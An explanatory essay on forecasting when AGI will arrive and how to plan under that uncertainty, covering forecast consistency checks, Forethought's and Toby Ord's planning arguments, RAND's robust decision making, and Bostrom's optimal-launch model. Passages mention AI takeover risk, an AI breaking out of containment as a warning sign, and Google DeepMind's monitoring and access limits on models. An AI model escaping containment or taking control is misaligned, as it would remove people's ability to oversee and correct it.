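*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* gives another measure of how accurate the 25-year nuclear forecasts were. For a pair of countries where one acquired nuclear weapons and the other did not, specialists had given the higher probability to the one that did 97% of the time, and generalists 89%. The paper attributes these high scores to a mixture of unusually good forecasters and easy questions.

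The questions were easier than predicting when AGI will arrive. Tetlock and colleagues chose things that change slowly and have known causes, and 65% of all the answers were zero. The study was also small, with 13 participants in 1988, including four nuclear specialists, and 34 in 1997, including eleven. A forecast of chip production might resemble the nuclear questions, because experts can see the factories being built, but forecasters have no earlier cases of AGI to learn from.

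The study included one event without a useful track record. In 1997 participants estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. For the next 25 years, nuclear specialists gave 11% on average and the others 18%. No one used one in that time, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse if someone had. For the next 50 years, the two groups gave almost the same answer, 29% and 30%, so knowing which group had the better record didn't help with the longer forecast.

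### Checking whether the numbers fit together

Some forecasting errors are visible before the outcome is known. Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, asked readers for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain various results for AI in 2027. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that no result could fall within more than half of them. If the readers had judged their uncertainty well, about nine in ten ranges would contain the result.

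Forecasts for different years should also be consistent with each other. If an event has a 20% chance of happening within five years and the yearly chance stays constant, it has a 36% chance within ten years and a 67% chance within 25. Most of Tetlock's participants raised their estimates too little as the period grew. The nuclear specialists came closest to the correct pattern and were also the most accurate. A forecaster may have good reasons to expect the yearly chance to change, but should be able to explain them.

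A third check concerns how a forecast changes. Today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities that the forecaster expects to hold later, weighted by how likely each one is:

probability now = chance of finding A × probability after A + chance of finding B × probability after B + …

If someone gives AGI by 2050 a 30% chance but expects, on average, to give it 40% next year, they already believe the evidence supports 40% and should forecast 40% now.

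The rule allows some predictable changes, so a long run of small moves in one direction isn't always a mistake. Suppose AGI has a steady 2% chance of arriving each year. At the end of 2026, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 38.4%. If 2027 passes without AGI, the chance falls to 37.2%. The forecaster can be 98% sure of that small drop and still be consistent, because the 2% chance that AGI arrives and the figure jumps to 100% keeps the probability-weighted average at 38.4%.

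### The fall on Metaculus

In August 2020, Barnett (2020) asked users of the forecasting website Metaculus, *When will the first general AI system be devised*? They first put it about fifty years away, but within about four years, 80,000 Hours reports, they put it about five years away.

The rule limits how often this should happen. Suppose that in 2020 the users had given a 10% chance of general AI by 2031. By December 2024 they gave 50%. A consistent forecast that starts at 10% should reach 50% at most one time in five, because otherwise its average would be above 10% even if it fell to zero in all the other cases. A one-in-five surprise would not be strong evidence of a mistake. But if the users had started at 2%, the limit would be one in 25, and the rise would look much more like a mistake.

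It's less clear that anyone could have used the forecast's own history to predict its fall. By the end of 2024, the expected wait had shrunk by about eleven years for each year that passed. Extending that trend would have put AGI's arrival around the middle of 2025. But by October 2025 the Metaculus median had moved later, to October 2033, and in 2026 it moved earlier again, to November 2030.

AI researchers' forecasts also reversed direction. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that when a 2019 survey returned to people who had answered AI Impacts' questions in 2016, their combined forecast for human-level AI had moved from 2062 to 2076. Forecasts became much earlier soon afterwards, so anyone who had extrapolated from that change would have expected them to move in the wrong direction.

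Individual forecasters have also changed direction. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks people who had published at least two forecasts. In 2023 and 2024, most of them moved their dates earlier. In 2025, most of those who changed their dates moved them later. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their date moved it earlier. The comparison is rough, because the forecasters used different definitions of AGI and the analyst had to guess some of their ranges.

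*Is Metaculus slow to update?* looked for momentum in the forecasts on about 1,000 yes-or-no questions on the site. If users had been slow to react to news, a rise one day would have made another rise more likely the next day, but it made one less likely. This is mild evidence that users are not slow to update, but they could react well from day to day and still share a wrong assumption for years.

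Someone with a better understanding of AI could have predicted the fall in the Metaculus forecast. Kokotajlo's median was already 2030 in November 2020, when Metaculus users still expected AGI to be decades away, and his reasons were public. If the users made a mistake, it was probably underrating the case for fast progress rather than ignoring a trend in their own forecasts.

Some of the movement may also have come from a change in who was forecasting. The consistency rule applies to one person's beliefs, but a crowd's median can move when new people join, even if nobody changes their mind. 80,000 Hours notes that the site seems to attract people unusually interested in AI. It also criticises the definition for requiring skill with robots but not the ability to work on long projects or find new scientific ideas.

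### Saying in advance what would count

A forecast can be consistent and still be useless if the forecaster explains away every surprise. In September 2026 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson complained of a "neverending shell game" in which people say they will take AI seriously once it does some dramatic thing, but when it does, they say that nobody ever doubted it would and pick something else. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years earlier he and his most sceptical colleagues would have named AI agents breaking out of containment and AI solving Millennium Prize problems as signs that it was time to panic.

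He proposes that people imagine sending today's news to themselves twenty years ago, and ask whether their earlier selves would have seen in it the start of runaway AI progress. His own answer is yes. The test is a good way to catch people who have forgotten what they used to believe. It is weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive, because the earlier self may have been wrong about which achievements would signal it. For example, many people in 2006 would have assumed that any AI able to solve a Millennium problem could also run a café, but an AI that ran one in Stockholm in 2026 did so at a heavy loss.

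There can be honest reasons to change the test. But someone who changes it has also learned that they misjudged what is difficult, and should become less confident. It is hard to get people to do this after the fact. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters argued for four months about threats to humanity, including AI. Although they had incentives to persuade each other, neither side changed its views much.

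Tetlock and his colleagues suggest settling the terms first. Each side says how likely it thinks a result is and how far that result would change its mind, and reviewers keep a record of anyone who backs out. For example, suppose someone gives AGI before 2046 a 20% chance. They choose a sign that has an 80% chance of appearing by 2030 if AGI will come before 2046, and a 20% chance otherwise. If the sign appears, their new probability should be:

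(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 50%

If the sign doesn't appear, the same calculation gives about 6%. The overall chance of seeing the sign is 32%, so the average probability afterward is 32% × 50% + 68% × 6% ≈ 20%, the same as before, as the consistency rule requires. A sign that was equally likely either way would leave the probability at 20% whether or not it appeared.

When Field and colleagues asked AI researchers what would change their minds about AI automating AI research, coding ability came up eight times. Several mentioned AI finishing longer tasks, such as ones that take 40 hours. Three answers concerned a large increase in researchers' productivity, which one person put at tenfold. Two said they would watch for companies keeping their best models to themselves.

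These signs suit someone who doubts that AI can speed up research. Someone who expects AGI to be late because open-ended work is hard needs a different sign. They might predict that at the end of 2029, expert reviewers will still accept research papers written by unaided AI agents less often than papers by people. If reviewers accept the AI papers at least as often by then, that person should expect AGI sooner.

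People with short timelines need to do the same. If 2028 ends without the superhuman AI researcher that Lifland and colleagues expect in 2027, and nobody has deliberately slowed development, they should move their dates later. They can also change the tests they use. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project said Kokotajlo now thought an Automated Coder would need a time horizon of one year rather than three, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The lower requirement made his forecast earlier, but the group published the change and the reason for it, so readers could decide whether they agreed.

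### A checklist for a new forecast

1. Define the event, say who will decide whether it has happened, and state whether the forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down.
2. Give probabilities for several fixed years, including one far beyond the median.
3. Work out the yearly chance that these probabilities imply, and explain any large rise or fall in it.
4. Ask what probability the same year is likely to get twelve months from now. If the average answer is different, change the forecast today.
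5. Add a few questions that will have answers within two years, and choose ones on which people with different timelines disagree.
6. Name a sign and a deadline, and write down the new probability both if the sign appears and if it doesn't.
7. After a miss, record which assumption failed before making the next forecast.

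## How should people plan when the date could be near or far?

Even a forecast that meets every item on this checklist may give a range of half a century for AGI's arrival, and people still have to choose careers and spend research budgets this year. A one-year project would be ready for nearly any arrival date, while an eight-year project might do much more good but could finish too late.

### Probability times leverage

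To compare such projects, a planner needs to know two things about each possible date: how likely it is, and how much good the project would do if AGI arrived then. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) uses the word "leverage" for the second. The worth of a project is the sum over all the dates:

worth = P(date 1) × leverage at date 1 + P(date 2) × leverage at date 2 + …

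Suppose that AGI will arrive in 2028, 2037 or 2060, and that a researcher has two options at the end of 2026. She could improve the safety tests that companies run on their existing models. This would help within a year, but keeping the tests up to date would then take all her time. Or she could accept a donor's offer, which expires this month, to found an institute that trains people in a new field. The institute would do no good for its first eight years. In invented units, the good each project does might be:

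| | AGI in 2028 | AGI in 2037 | AGI in 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tests | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Institute | 0 | 8 | 12 |

The tests are worth less at later dates because other people would probably have done similar work by then. If she gives the three dates probabilities of 60%, 25% and 15%, the tests are worth 7.3 and the institute 3.8. If she gives them 25%, 45% and 30%, the tests are worth 4.9 and the institute 7.2, so she should choose the institute.

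The two projects are worth the same if she gives 2028 a 7 in 17 chance, or about 41%, and divides the remaining probability equally between 2037 and 2060. With that equal split, she only has to judge whether the real chance of 2028 is higher or lower than 41%, so she can decide without a precise forecast.

Her choice should depend on how much good one more person would do. If many researchers are already improving safety tests, her own work on the tests might do only 6 units of good in 2028 instead of 10. She should then join them only if the chance of AGI in 2028 exceeds 54%.

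### Why picking one date goes wrong

Planning for the median date simplifies the problem but can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose the researcher gives the three dates probabilities of 45%, 40% and 15%. Her median is 2037, when the institute would do twice as much good as the tests. But when all three dates are weighted by probability, the tests are worth 6.4 and the institute only 5.0, because there is a 45% chance that the institute comes too late.

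Toby Ord makes a broader case against planning for one date in his essay for Forethought. He thinks most people should have "broad" timelines rather than short or long ones, and his own range runs from three years to a hundred. His main reason is that well-informed people disagree. Anyone confident in a narrow range of years must think those who disagree are very unlikely to see things more clearly, although among equals this should happen about half the time. He adds that experts' ranges are usually wide. In Epoch AI's 2023 summary of leading estimates, every 80% interval covered at least fifty years.

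Both reasons are somewhat weaker now. Kokotajlo's record justifies giving him some extra weight over other forecasters. His ranges have also narrowed. In August 2026 his 80% interval for an Automated Coder, an earlier milestone than transformative AI, was just over three years wide. Someone who trusts him more than everyone else could reasonably have a much narrower distribution than Ord's.

Ord also warns governments against treating uncertainty as permission to believe whichever date is convenient. If experts tell a mayor that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, the mayor can't carry on as if it won't, even though the experts consider that outcome credible too. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview with Rob Wiblin, he says the town needs an evacuation plan in case the volcano erupts within a year, and should also start building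 earthworks to divert the lava in case the eruption is ten years away.

The other mistake is to wait until the date is clear. Ord thinks it probably won't be clear until transformative AI is almost here, when governments will have time only for crude emergency measures.

### How much a slow project loses

Ord once believed there was no time to write another book about the risks of advanced technology. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect, including the time to sell the idea, write it, publish it and find readers. But he gives transformative AI only about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have.

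If *p* is the chance that AGI arrives before a slow project produces results, the project's expected value is 1 − *p* times its full value. It is still a better choice than a quick alternative if its full value is more than 1/(1 − *p*) times as high. The slow project has to be more than 1.25 times as good if *p* is 20%, and more than twice as good if *p* is 50%.

This is a simplification, because quick work now has another advantage. Few people work on AI safety and governance compared with how many likely will later, so each person's contribution counts for more. Ord says this can matter more than the risk of finishing too late. Even so, he guesses that someone whose best option would take five to ten years should stick with it about half the time, since a person's best option is often several times better than their second best.

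In July 2026 Ord's median forecast was still 2038, and he told Wiblin that a five-year project might lose 20% to 50% of its value. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. On those odds, a five-year project would have to be at least 1.5 to 2.9 times as good as a quick one to be worth choosing, and better still once the chance of arrival from 2028 to 2031 is included. By contrast, the answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, so even a twelve-year project would keep about 80% of its value.

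The shorter forecasts therefore make a slow project harder to justify, but they don't rule one out. If a project has only a 20% chance of finishing in time, it is still worth starting if it is ten times as good as the alternative, but not if it is only slightly better.

Forecasts can also change much faster than a slow project can. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first three months of 2026, and it was earlier still by August. Wiblin brought his AGI timeline forward by about a year in the first half of 2026. Someone who started again after every change like this would never finish an eight-year project. A new forecast justifies changing projects only if it passes the point where a different project becomes the better choice, and by enough to make up for the work already done.

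### Whether effort does more good at an early date or a late one

People who want to concentrate on short timelines often argue that work makes the most difference if AGI comes soon, because few people are working on the problem yet and AI is more likely to take control from humanity if it arrives before anyone is ready. Forethought accepts both points but thinks they leave out a great deal. It compares three dates by which AI might do all the research on improving AI: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

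If AGI arrives in 2027, one of today's leading American companies will probably build it first, mostly through better software, and the world will look much as it does now. If it arrives in 2035, governments and businesses will have had years to get used to AI, but a Chinese company may be in the lead. If it arrives in 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. Progress afterward is also likely to be slower, which would leave more time to use human-level AI for safety work.

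If AGI arrives later, people who work on its risks will have more time to learn and to grow in number. Forethought reports that the effective altruism community, whose members try to do as much good as they can with their time and money, has grown by roughly 10–25% a year. If that continued, its resources would be two to six times larger in eight years, and about six to 55 times larger in eighteen. The top of that range is hard to believe, because movements run out of people who are easy to recruit. Governments and other funders would probably also be spending more by then, leaving fewer good opportunities.

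Forethought's less familiar point is that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well:

worth of preventing takeover = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover

The note's two authors, Mia and Will, each estimated the second part for all three dates. They multiplied four probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier things on the list have gone well. These are Mia's:

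| If AI does not take over, the chance that | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| fewer than 20 people do not end up controlling nearly everything | 76% | 80% | 75% |
| no other global catastrophe ruins the future | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| enough people with good values have power | 57% | 65% | 55% |
| they avoid later errors in developing their values or bargaining with others | 50% | 55% | 40% |
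| **Product** | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The note gives 0.14 for Mia's 2045 figure, but her four probabilities multiply to 0.16. Will's figures are much lower, at 0.044 for 2027, 0.068 for 2035 and 0.043 for 2045, mainly because he thinks good enough values are much rarer. Both give 2035 the highest figure. In the 2027 case, very fast progress makes it easier for a small group to seize power, and in the 2045 case, authoritarian governments are likely to have more influence.

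Mia estimates that preventing a takeover in 2035 is worth 29% more than preventing one in 2027, and Will estimates 54% more. These differences are small given how rough the numbers are. Mia and Will describe several of the numbers as "illegible guesses" and say they could easily have put 2027 first on another day.

Differences in what people can contribute probably matter more, and they are why Forethought advises researchers and funders differently. An experienced researcher can start work today, but a funder would struggle to spend billions of dollars well by the end of 2027 because new organisations take time to hire and train people. With more time, the funder could expand gradually and might eventually pay for large numbers of AI researchers to work on safety.

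For example, suppose a researcher and a funder both give 2027 a 45% chance and 2035 a 20% chance, and both accept Mia's values. With invented numbers for their impact, the researcher could reduce takeover risk by two units in 2027 or one in 2035, while the funder could reduce it by one unit in 2027 or four in 2035.

| | Aim at 2027 | Aim at 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 0.45 × 2 × 0.21 = 0.19 | 0.20 × 1 × 0.27 = 0.05 |
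| Funder | 0.45 × 1 × 0.21 = 0.09 | 0.20 × 4 × 0.27 = 0.22 |

They agree about the forecast, but the researcher should prepare for 2027 and the funder for 2035.

Some people work on making the future better if AI does not take over, for example by preventing coups. The value of that work depends on the chance that humanity avoids an AI takeover. Forethought thinks this chance is higher if AGI arrives later, so it tentatively advises these people to plan for AGI arriving around 2045.

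The note deliberately leaves out how likely each date is, and this omission matters more now than it did in January. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher, which is close to Forethought's milestone, to arrive in 2027. For a person who can reduce takeover risk equally at both dates, Mia's and Will's estimates favour 2035 only if it is at least 65–78% as likely as 2027, which few people who accept the November forecast would believe. A funder can still have reason to favour 2035, as in the example, but only because its money would achieve so much more by then.

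### What a long wait favours

Ord considered a similar problem in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project on when to do different kinds of work against existential risk. The main reason to wait is what he calls nearsightedness. People can't see distant problems clearly, so someone might spend a decade on the wrong risk, or on a question that other researchers would have answered anyway. He thought research on a specific risk might have less than a tenth of the value if done early that it would have later.

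Other kinds of work are better done early. Changing a movement's direction helps more before it has gone far the wrong way. Skills and influence are useful for longer if people acquire them sooner. Because a movement's growth compounds, Ord thought an hour spent building one might produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to happen in sequence, with each step depending on the one before, so adding more researchers at the last minute wouldn't help. Ord was least sure about this last reason because he didn't know how many years of sequential work would be necessary.

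Ord assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away, and concluded that people should spend the following decade mostly on growth, training and choosing a direction, leaving most of the specific research until later. Someone who expects AGI in 2060 is in much the same position today. But someone who shares Ord's present median of 2038 has about twelve years left, and the decade he set aside for preparation is over, so by his argument they should now put much more effort into direct research.

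His examples of successful slow work are encouraging, though he chose them after they had succeeded. In 2009 he co-founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have joined. When he met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, he didn't know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", which is now a field with hundreds of practitioners. Many attempts to found a field or a movement fail, and a fair estimate of the value of such work has to include them.

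If AGI is a long way off, it also makes sense to teach school pupils about the subject, support political candidates who are still in junior offices, and build up AI safety research in China. Theoretical work on how to make AI safe also becomes more valuable, since it may need many steps and does not depend on the details of today's models.

Plans that rely on today's companies and governments lose value the longer AGI takes to arrive. Nine years before Ord wrote his 2026 essay, there were no large language models. In another nine years, the leading AI companies may be different, and American limits on chip exports may have pushed China into building a strong chip industry. Ord would therefore be less willing to compromise his principles to please whoever is in charge now, and would spend less time following the daily AI news. He told Wiblin that building a European alternative to American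 AI would be pointless if AGI were two years away, but could be the most important project of all if it were ten years away.

Some resources are useful whether AGI arrives soon or much later. Money, political influence and people with general skills can move to whichever problem turns out to matter. Researchers who prepare for AGI in 2028 can also turn to other problems if it doesn't arrive then, so their work is rarely a complete waste.

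### When a named year passes

Ord thinks giving a single year is risky even when the forecast behind it is sensible. A forecaster may mean the year as a median, but Ord says most people hear it as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining". He expects those complaints in 2027, because so many news outlets reported the *AI 2027* scenario as a firm prediction.

Lifland and colleagues have since added to that risk by putting 2027 in the title of their November update. The update is more careful than its title, but far more people will remember the title. By their own estimates, AI could easily still be unable to automate all white-collar work when 2028 begins. If it is, people may stop listening to them, and to others who worry about AI, years before the danger arrives.

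The rule can count this harm as negative leverage at later dates. Suppose that naming 2027 in a campaign does 3 extra units of good if AGI arrives by 2028, because governments act faster, and 2 units of harm if it arrives later. The campaign should then name the year only if the chance of AGI by 2028 is above 40%. By this test, Lifland and colleagues, who want companies to pause or slow down immediately, could defend their title, but Ord, whose median is 2038, could not. Also giving the chance of AGI by a later year would reduce the harm with little downside.

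### Plans that do tolerably at every date

Probability times leverage is hard to use when people can't agree on the probabilities. Robust decision making is a method for such cases. Robert Lempert and other researchers at RAND developed it, and American officials have used it to plan for water shortages on the Colorado River. Instead of seeking the best plan for the most likely future, they look for one that does tolerably in a wide range of futures. The method has five steps:

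1. List the goals, the available plans and the things nobody knows.
2. Test each plan in a large number of possible futures, usually with a computer model.
3. Find the futures in which a plan fails, and work out what they have in common.
4. Compare the plans, and ask how likely the bad futures would have to be to change the choice.
5. Design a better plan, often one that changes course when a warning sign appears, and test it again.

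One common way to compare plans is by regret, which is how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best plan for that future. Suppose a funder can pay for the safety tests, the institute, or half of each. If half the money does half the good, the mixed plan does 5, 6 and 7 units of good at the three dates, and the regrets are:

| Plan | AGI in 2028 | AGI in 2037 | AGI in 2060 | Largest regret |
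|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tests | 0 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Institute | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Half of each | 5 | 2 | 5 | 5 |

Someone who wanted to limit their worst-case regret would choose the mixed plan. The fifth step might produce an even better plan. If the donor agreed to extend the offer by two years, the researcher could improve safety tests until the end of 2028 and then found the institute if AGI hadn't arrived. The institute would be ready at the end of 2036, just in time for 2037. The extension is valuable because it lets her put off the choice until she knows more.

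Critics object that limiting regret can mean giving up a lot of expected good. With the first set of probabilities (60%, 25% and 15%), the mixed plan is worth about 5.6, compared with 7.3 for the tests alone. With the second set, it is worth about 6.1, compared with 7.2 for the institute. Ord lists choosing a plan to minimise regret as a common mistake in thinking about timelines. He is referring to the fear of feeling like a "chump" after years on a project that AI makes obsolete, not to RAND's method, but the same objection applies to anyone who ignores usable probabilities.

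A second problem is that adding a plan nobody would choose can change the answer. Suppose there is a fourth plan that does 2 units of harm if AGI arrives in 2028, nothing in 2037 and 18 units of good in 2060. Its largest regret is 12, so it is not the best choice. But including it raises the mixed plan's largest regret to 11, while the institute's stays at 10, so the funder should now switch to the institute. It is hard to see why a rejected plan should have this effect.

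The choice of futures also affects the result. An analyst who counts the futures in which a plan does well implicitly treats them all as equally likely. In the example, the institute does best at two of the three dates, but adding 2027, 2029 and 2030 would make that only two of six.

Supporters can reply that probabilities for an event like AGI are partly guesswork, so a plan that depends heavily on them is fragile. Their fourth step does use probability, but planners only have to judge whether the chance of AGI in 2028 is above or below 41%. People may be able to agree on that even if their median forecasts are decades apart.

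The two methods lead to more similar plans in practice than the example suggests, because the first few million dollars spent on a problem usually do more good than the next few million. If half the money did 70% of the good, the mixed plan would be worth about 7.8 with the first set of probabilities and 8.5 with the second, more than either of the other plans in each case. A funder who wanted the most expected good would therefore also split the money.

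One person usually can't split their time so easily, because a half-built institute may be useless. Ord argues that individuals should specialise, while governments and the wider safety community make sure somebody is preparing for each plausible period. He thinks governments prepare too little for AGI coming soon, and suspects that people already working on AI safety prepare too little for it coming late.

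### Google DeepMind's choice

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind dealt with not knowing when AGI would arrive. It defines AGI as a system at least as good as the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. Shah, Irpan and colleagues were highly uncertain about the date but thought 2030 was plausible, so they chose an "anytime" approach, with safety measures that the company could put in place quickly whenever it needed them.

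Most of these measures fit the way companies already build AI. Developers can monitor a model for signs of misuse and restrict who can use its most dangerous abilities. They can also limit what the model itself can access, as a bank might with an employee it doesn't fully trust. Shah and colleagues left out more fundamental research that might make AI safer but could take many years.

Their plan works well if AGI comes early, and also works if it comes late but developers still build it in roughly the same way. They considered two ways that assumption could fail. If current methods stopped improving, much of their work would become less relevant, but the danger would also grow more slowly. If a different method replaced current ones, many of the plans would no longer be suitable, and the company would have to rethink its approach. They thought a replacement unlikely, but they examined the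 evidence only as far as 2030, and a new method is much more likely to appear by 2060 than by 2028.

The choice still makes sense for Google DeepMind. If AGI arrives in 2028, it may have to make its own systems safe at short notice, and nobody outside the company can do that for it. Universities and foundations don't have that responsibility, so they are better placed to fund the slower research that Shah and colleagues left out.

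## How long would it be worth waiting for safer AGI?

A company that becomes able to build AGI could spend months or years making it safer before launching it. During that time, people would keep dying of diseases that AGI might cure, and the world would stay exposed to wars and pandemics that it might help prevent. How long it is worth waiting depends on how fast the danger from AGI falls and on whose lives we count.

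### Two kinds of risk, two ways of counting people

State risk builds up with time spent in a condition, while step risk comes from moving to a new one. A family living below a cracked dam faces a state risk that grows with every month they stay. If they leave by boat across a flooded river, they face a step risk once. Waiting for the water to drop makes the crossing safer, but the dam might burst first.

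The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies the distinction to AI companies. Running today's most capable model carries a state risk for as long as it is in use, and advancing to a stronger model carries a step risk. Slowing down adds months of state risk and lowers the step risk only if safety researchers use the time well.

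Under a person-affecting view, only the interests of people alive now matter, while under an impersonal view, the interests of everyone who might ever live matter. Extinction is a disaster on both views because about eight billion people would die early, but the impersonal view also counts the loss of every later generation.

### Launch now or never

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) takes the person-affecting view and leaves the impersonal one for later work. He compares launching AGI to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, since about 170,000 people die every day.

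In his simplest model, humanity launches AGI today or never does. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy minus the median age. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that medicine will defeat ageing and that everyone will keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. That gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. Where *x* is the chance of failure, launching lengthens the average person's expected life if:

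(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. The limit is so high because 1,400 is 35 times 40. If AGI raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

### When to stop waiting

Humanity can also launch later. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before AGI (1/40, or 2.5%), *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *P* the chance that a launch at time *t* kills everyone. The expected years of life are then:

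*E*(*t*) = (1 − *e*^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + *e*^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *P*) / *m*₁

The first part is the time people live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow.

To find the best date, consider waiting one more year. The launch becomes safer, which adds 1,400 years multiplied by the fall in risk. People also get about one more year of ordinary life. But each of them has a chance *m*₀ of dying first and missing the launch, which was worth (1 − *P*) × 1,400 years to them. At the best date, the gains equal the loss:

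(fall in risk) / *m*₁ + 1 = *m*₀(1 − *P*) / *m*₁

Multiplying by *m*₁ and rearranging gives the rule for when to stop:

yearly fall in risk = *m*₀(1 − *P*) − *m*₁

Setting the slope of *E*(*t*) to zero gives the same result. People should keep waiting as long as the left side is larger.

Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. In the first year it falls by five percentage points, while the right side is 1.2 points, so waiting is clearly worthwhile. Each later fall is smaller, and the right side grows because people who die before the launch miss one that is more likely to succeed. The two sides meet at about two points a year after 9.4 years, when the risk has dropped to 19%.

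Bostrom's appendix gives the wait directly:

*t** = (1/*r*) × ln[ *p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ]

Here *p*₀ is the starting risk and *r* is the continuous rate at which it falls, which is 0.105 for a fall of 10% a year. The formula gives 9.4 years, which matches his table. For a starting risk of 95% that falls by 1% a year, the table misprints the wait as 14.3 years. That figure doesn't match the formula, and a reader who rebuilt the model found that it should be 31.4.

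In the 50% example, the average person can expect about 910 years of life from a launch after 9.4 years, compared with 700 from an immediate launch. The exact date makes little difference to their life expectancy. Launches after 5 years and after 15 years both give about 875 years, but the first has a 30% chance of killing everyone and the second has a 10% chance. Someone who cares only about their own lifespan has no reason to prefer either, but someone who cares even slightly about later generations should choose the second.

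### Why fast and slow progress both shorten the wait

The same rule gives the risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile:

*P** = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

For a starting risk of 50%, the results are:

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is below | Wait | Wait with 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | Never launch |
| 1% | 69% | None | 29.1 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
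| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |

The second column assumes no discounting. Suppose the starting risk is 50%. If it falls by 1% a year, the first year of waiting removes only half a percentage point, less than the 1.2 points needed to offset the chance of dying of something else in the meantime. If it falls by 90% a year, it reaches 5% after one year and 1% after 1.7 years, so waiting longer soon gains little. The longest worthwhile wait is about 9.6 years, when the risk falls by roughly 8% a year.

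Much longer waits make sense only if the risk starts very high and falls slowly. For a starting risk of 99% that falls by 0.1% a year, Bostrom calculates a wait of 58 years.

People's interests also conflict in ways the average doesn't show. In the example with 50% and 10%, someone who expects to live another ten years should want to wait only about four months, while someone with sixty years left should want to wait almost thirteen years. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor generally have the most to gain from an early launch, so giving extra weight to the worst-off would usually shorten the wait.

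### Discounting

Discounting gives a year of life less weight the later it comes. At 3% a year, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth as much as one today. The 1,400-year life is then worth about 33 undiscounted years, and the 40-year life about 18. The highest acceptable risk in the launch-or-never choice falls from 97% to 44%. The 97% figure therefore relies on people valuing a year of life in 3300 as much as one next year.

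When people have less to gain from a successful launch, they should wait longer for a safer one. But discounting can shorten the wait if life after AGI is much better, because impatient people want the improvement sooner. The 11.3-year wait in the table drops to 6.7 years if life becomes twice as good, and to 4.1 years if it becomes ten times as good.

Bostrom also allows for people valuing each extra year less when they already expect many. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it. If life after AGI is twice as good, this caution lengthens the wait from 6.7 years to 8.4.

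### Waiting before and after AGI exists

It is unrealistic to assume a single rate of safety progress, so Bostrom treats waiting before AGI exists separately from waiting afterward. Until AGI exists, safety researchers can study only its predecessors, and he expects moderate progress. Once it exists, they can test the real system and use it to help with the research. He expects progress to be very rapid for weeks or months, stay fast for about another year, then slow down and eventually almost stop.

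In most of his scenarios, the best plan is to pause for a few months or years once AGI exists but before releasing it widely. In some, it is even worth reaching AGI sooner so that the rapid progress can begin. His slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". These conclusions assume that somebody can choose the date and that a pause works as intended, and he lists many ways a real pause could backfire.

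If AGI is distant, the case for a long pause once it can be built is weaker. Suppose nobody can build AGI until the end of 2050, and that the risk would be 50% today but falls by 10% a year. By then it would be about 4%, well below the 19% limit. If researchers could then cut the risk by 90% a year because they had the real system, a further seven-month pause would still be worthwhile. But early research may be useless for a system that nobody has designed yet. In that case the risk would still be 50% in 2050, and the best pause would be 1.7 years.

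Nobody will know exactly how risky a system is when deciding whether to launch it, so Bostrom adds to his model safety tests that more dangerous systems are more likely to fail. The best launch date then depends on the results. If the system keeps passing, it is best to launch soon, and if it fails, it is best to keep working on it. In the model, this usually means launching within a year or two, unless the system was very dangerous to begin with.

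### What delay would cost

All these answers depend heavily on the assumption that AGI would let people live for 1,400 years. A survey of the LEAP panel in June and July 2026 suggests that many experts expect much less from rapid AI progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects American life expectancy, now 79, to reach 95 by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid, and 85 if it is slow.

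Rapid progress by 2030 may fall well short of superintelligence, so this doesn't refute Bostrom's assumption. But if AGI raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60 instead of 1,400, the 9.4-year wait would grow to about 19.5 years, because people who died before the launch would miss out on far fewer years of life.

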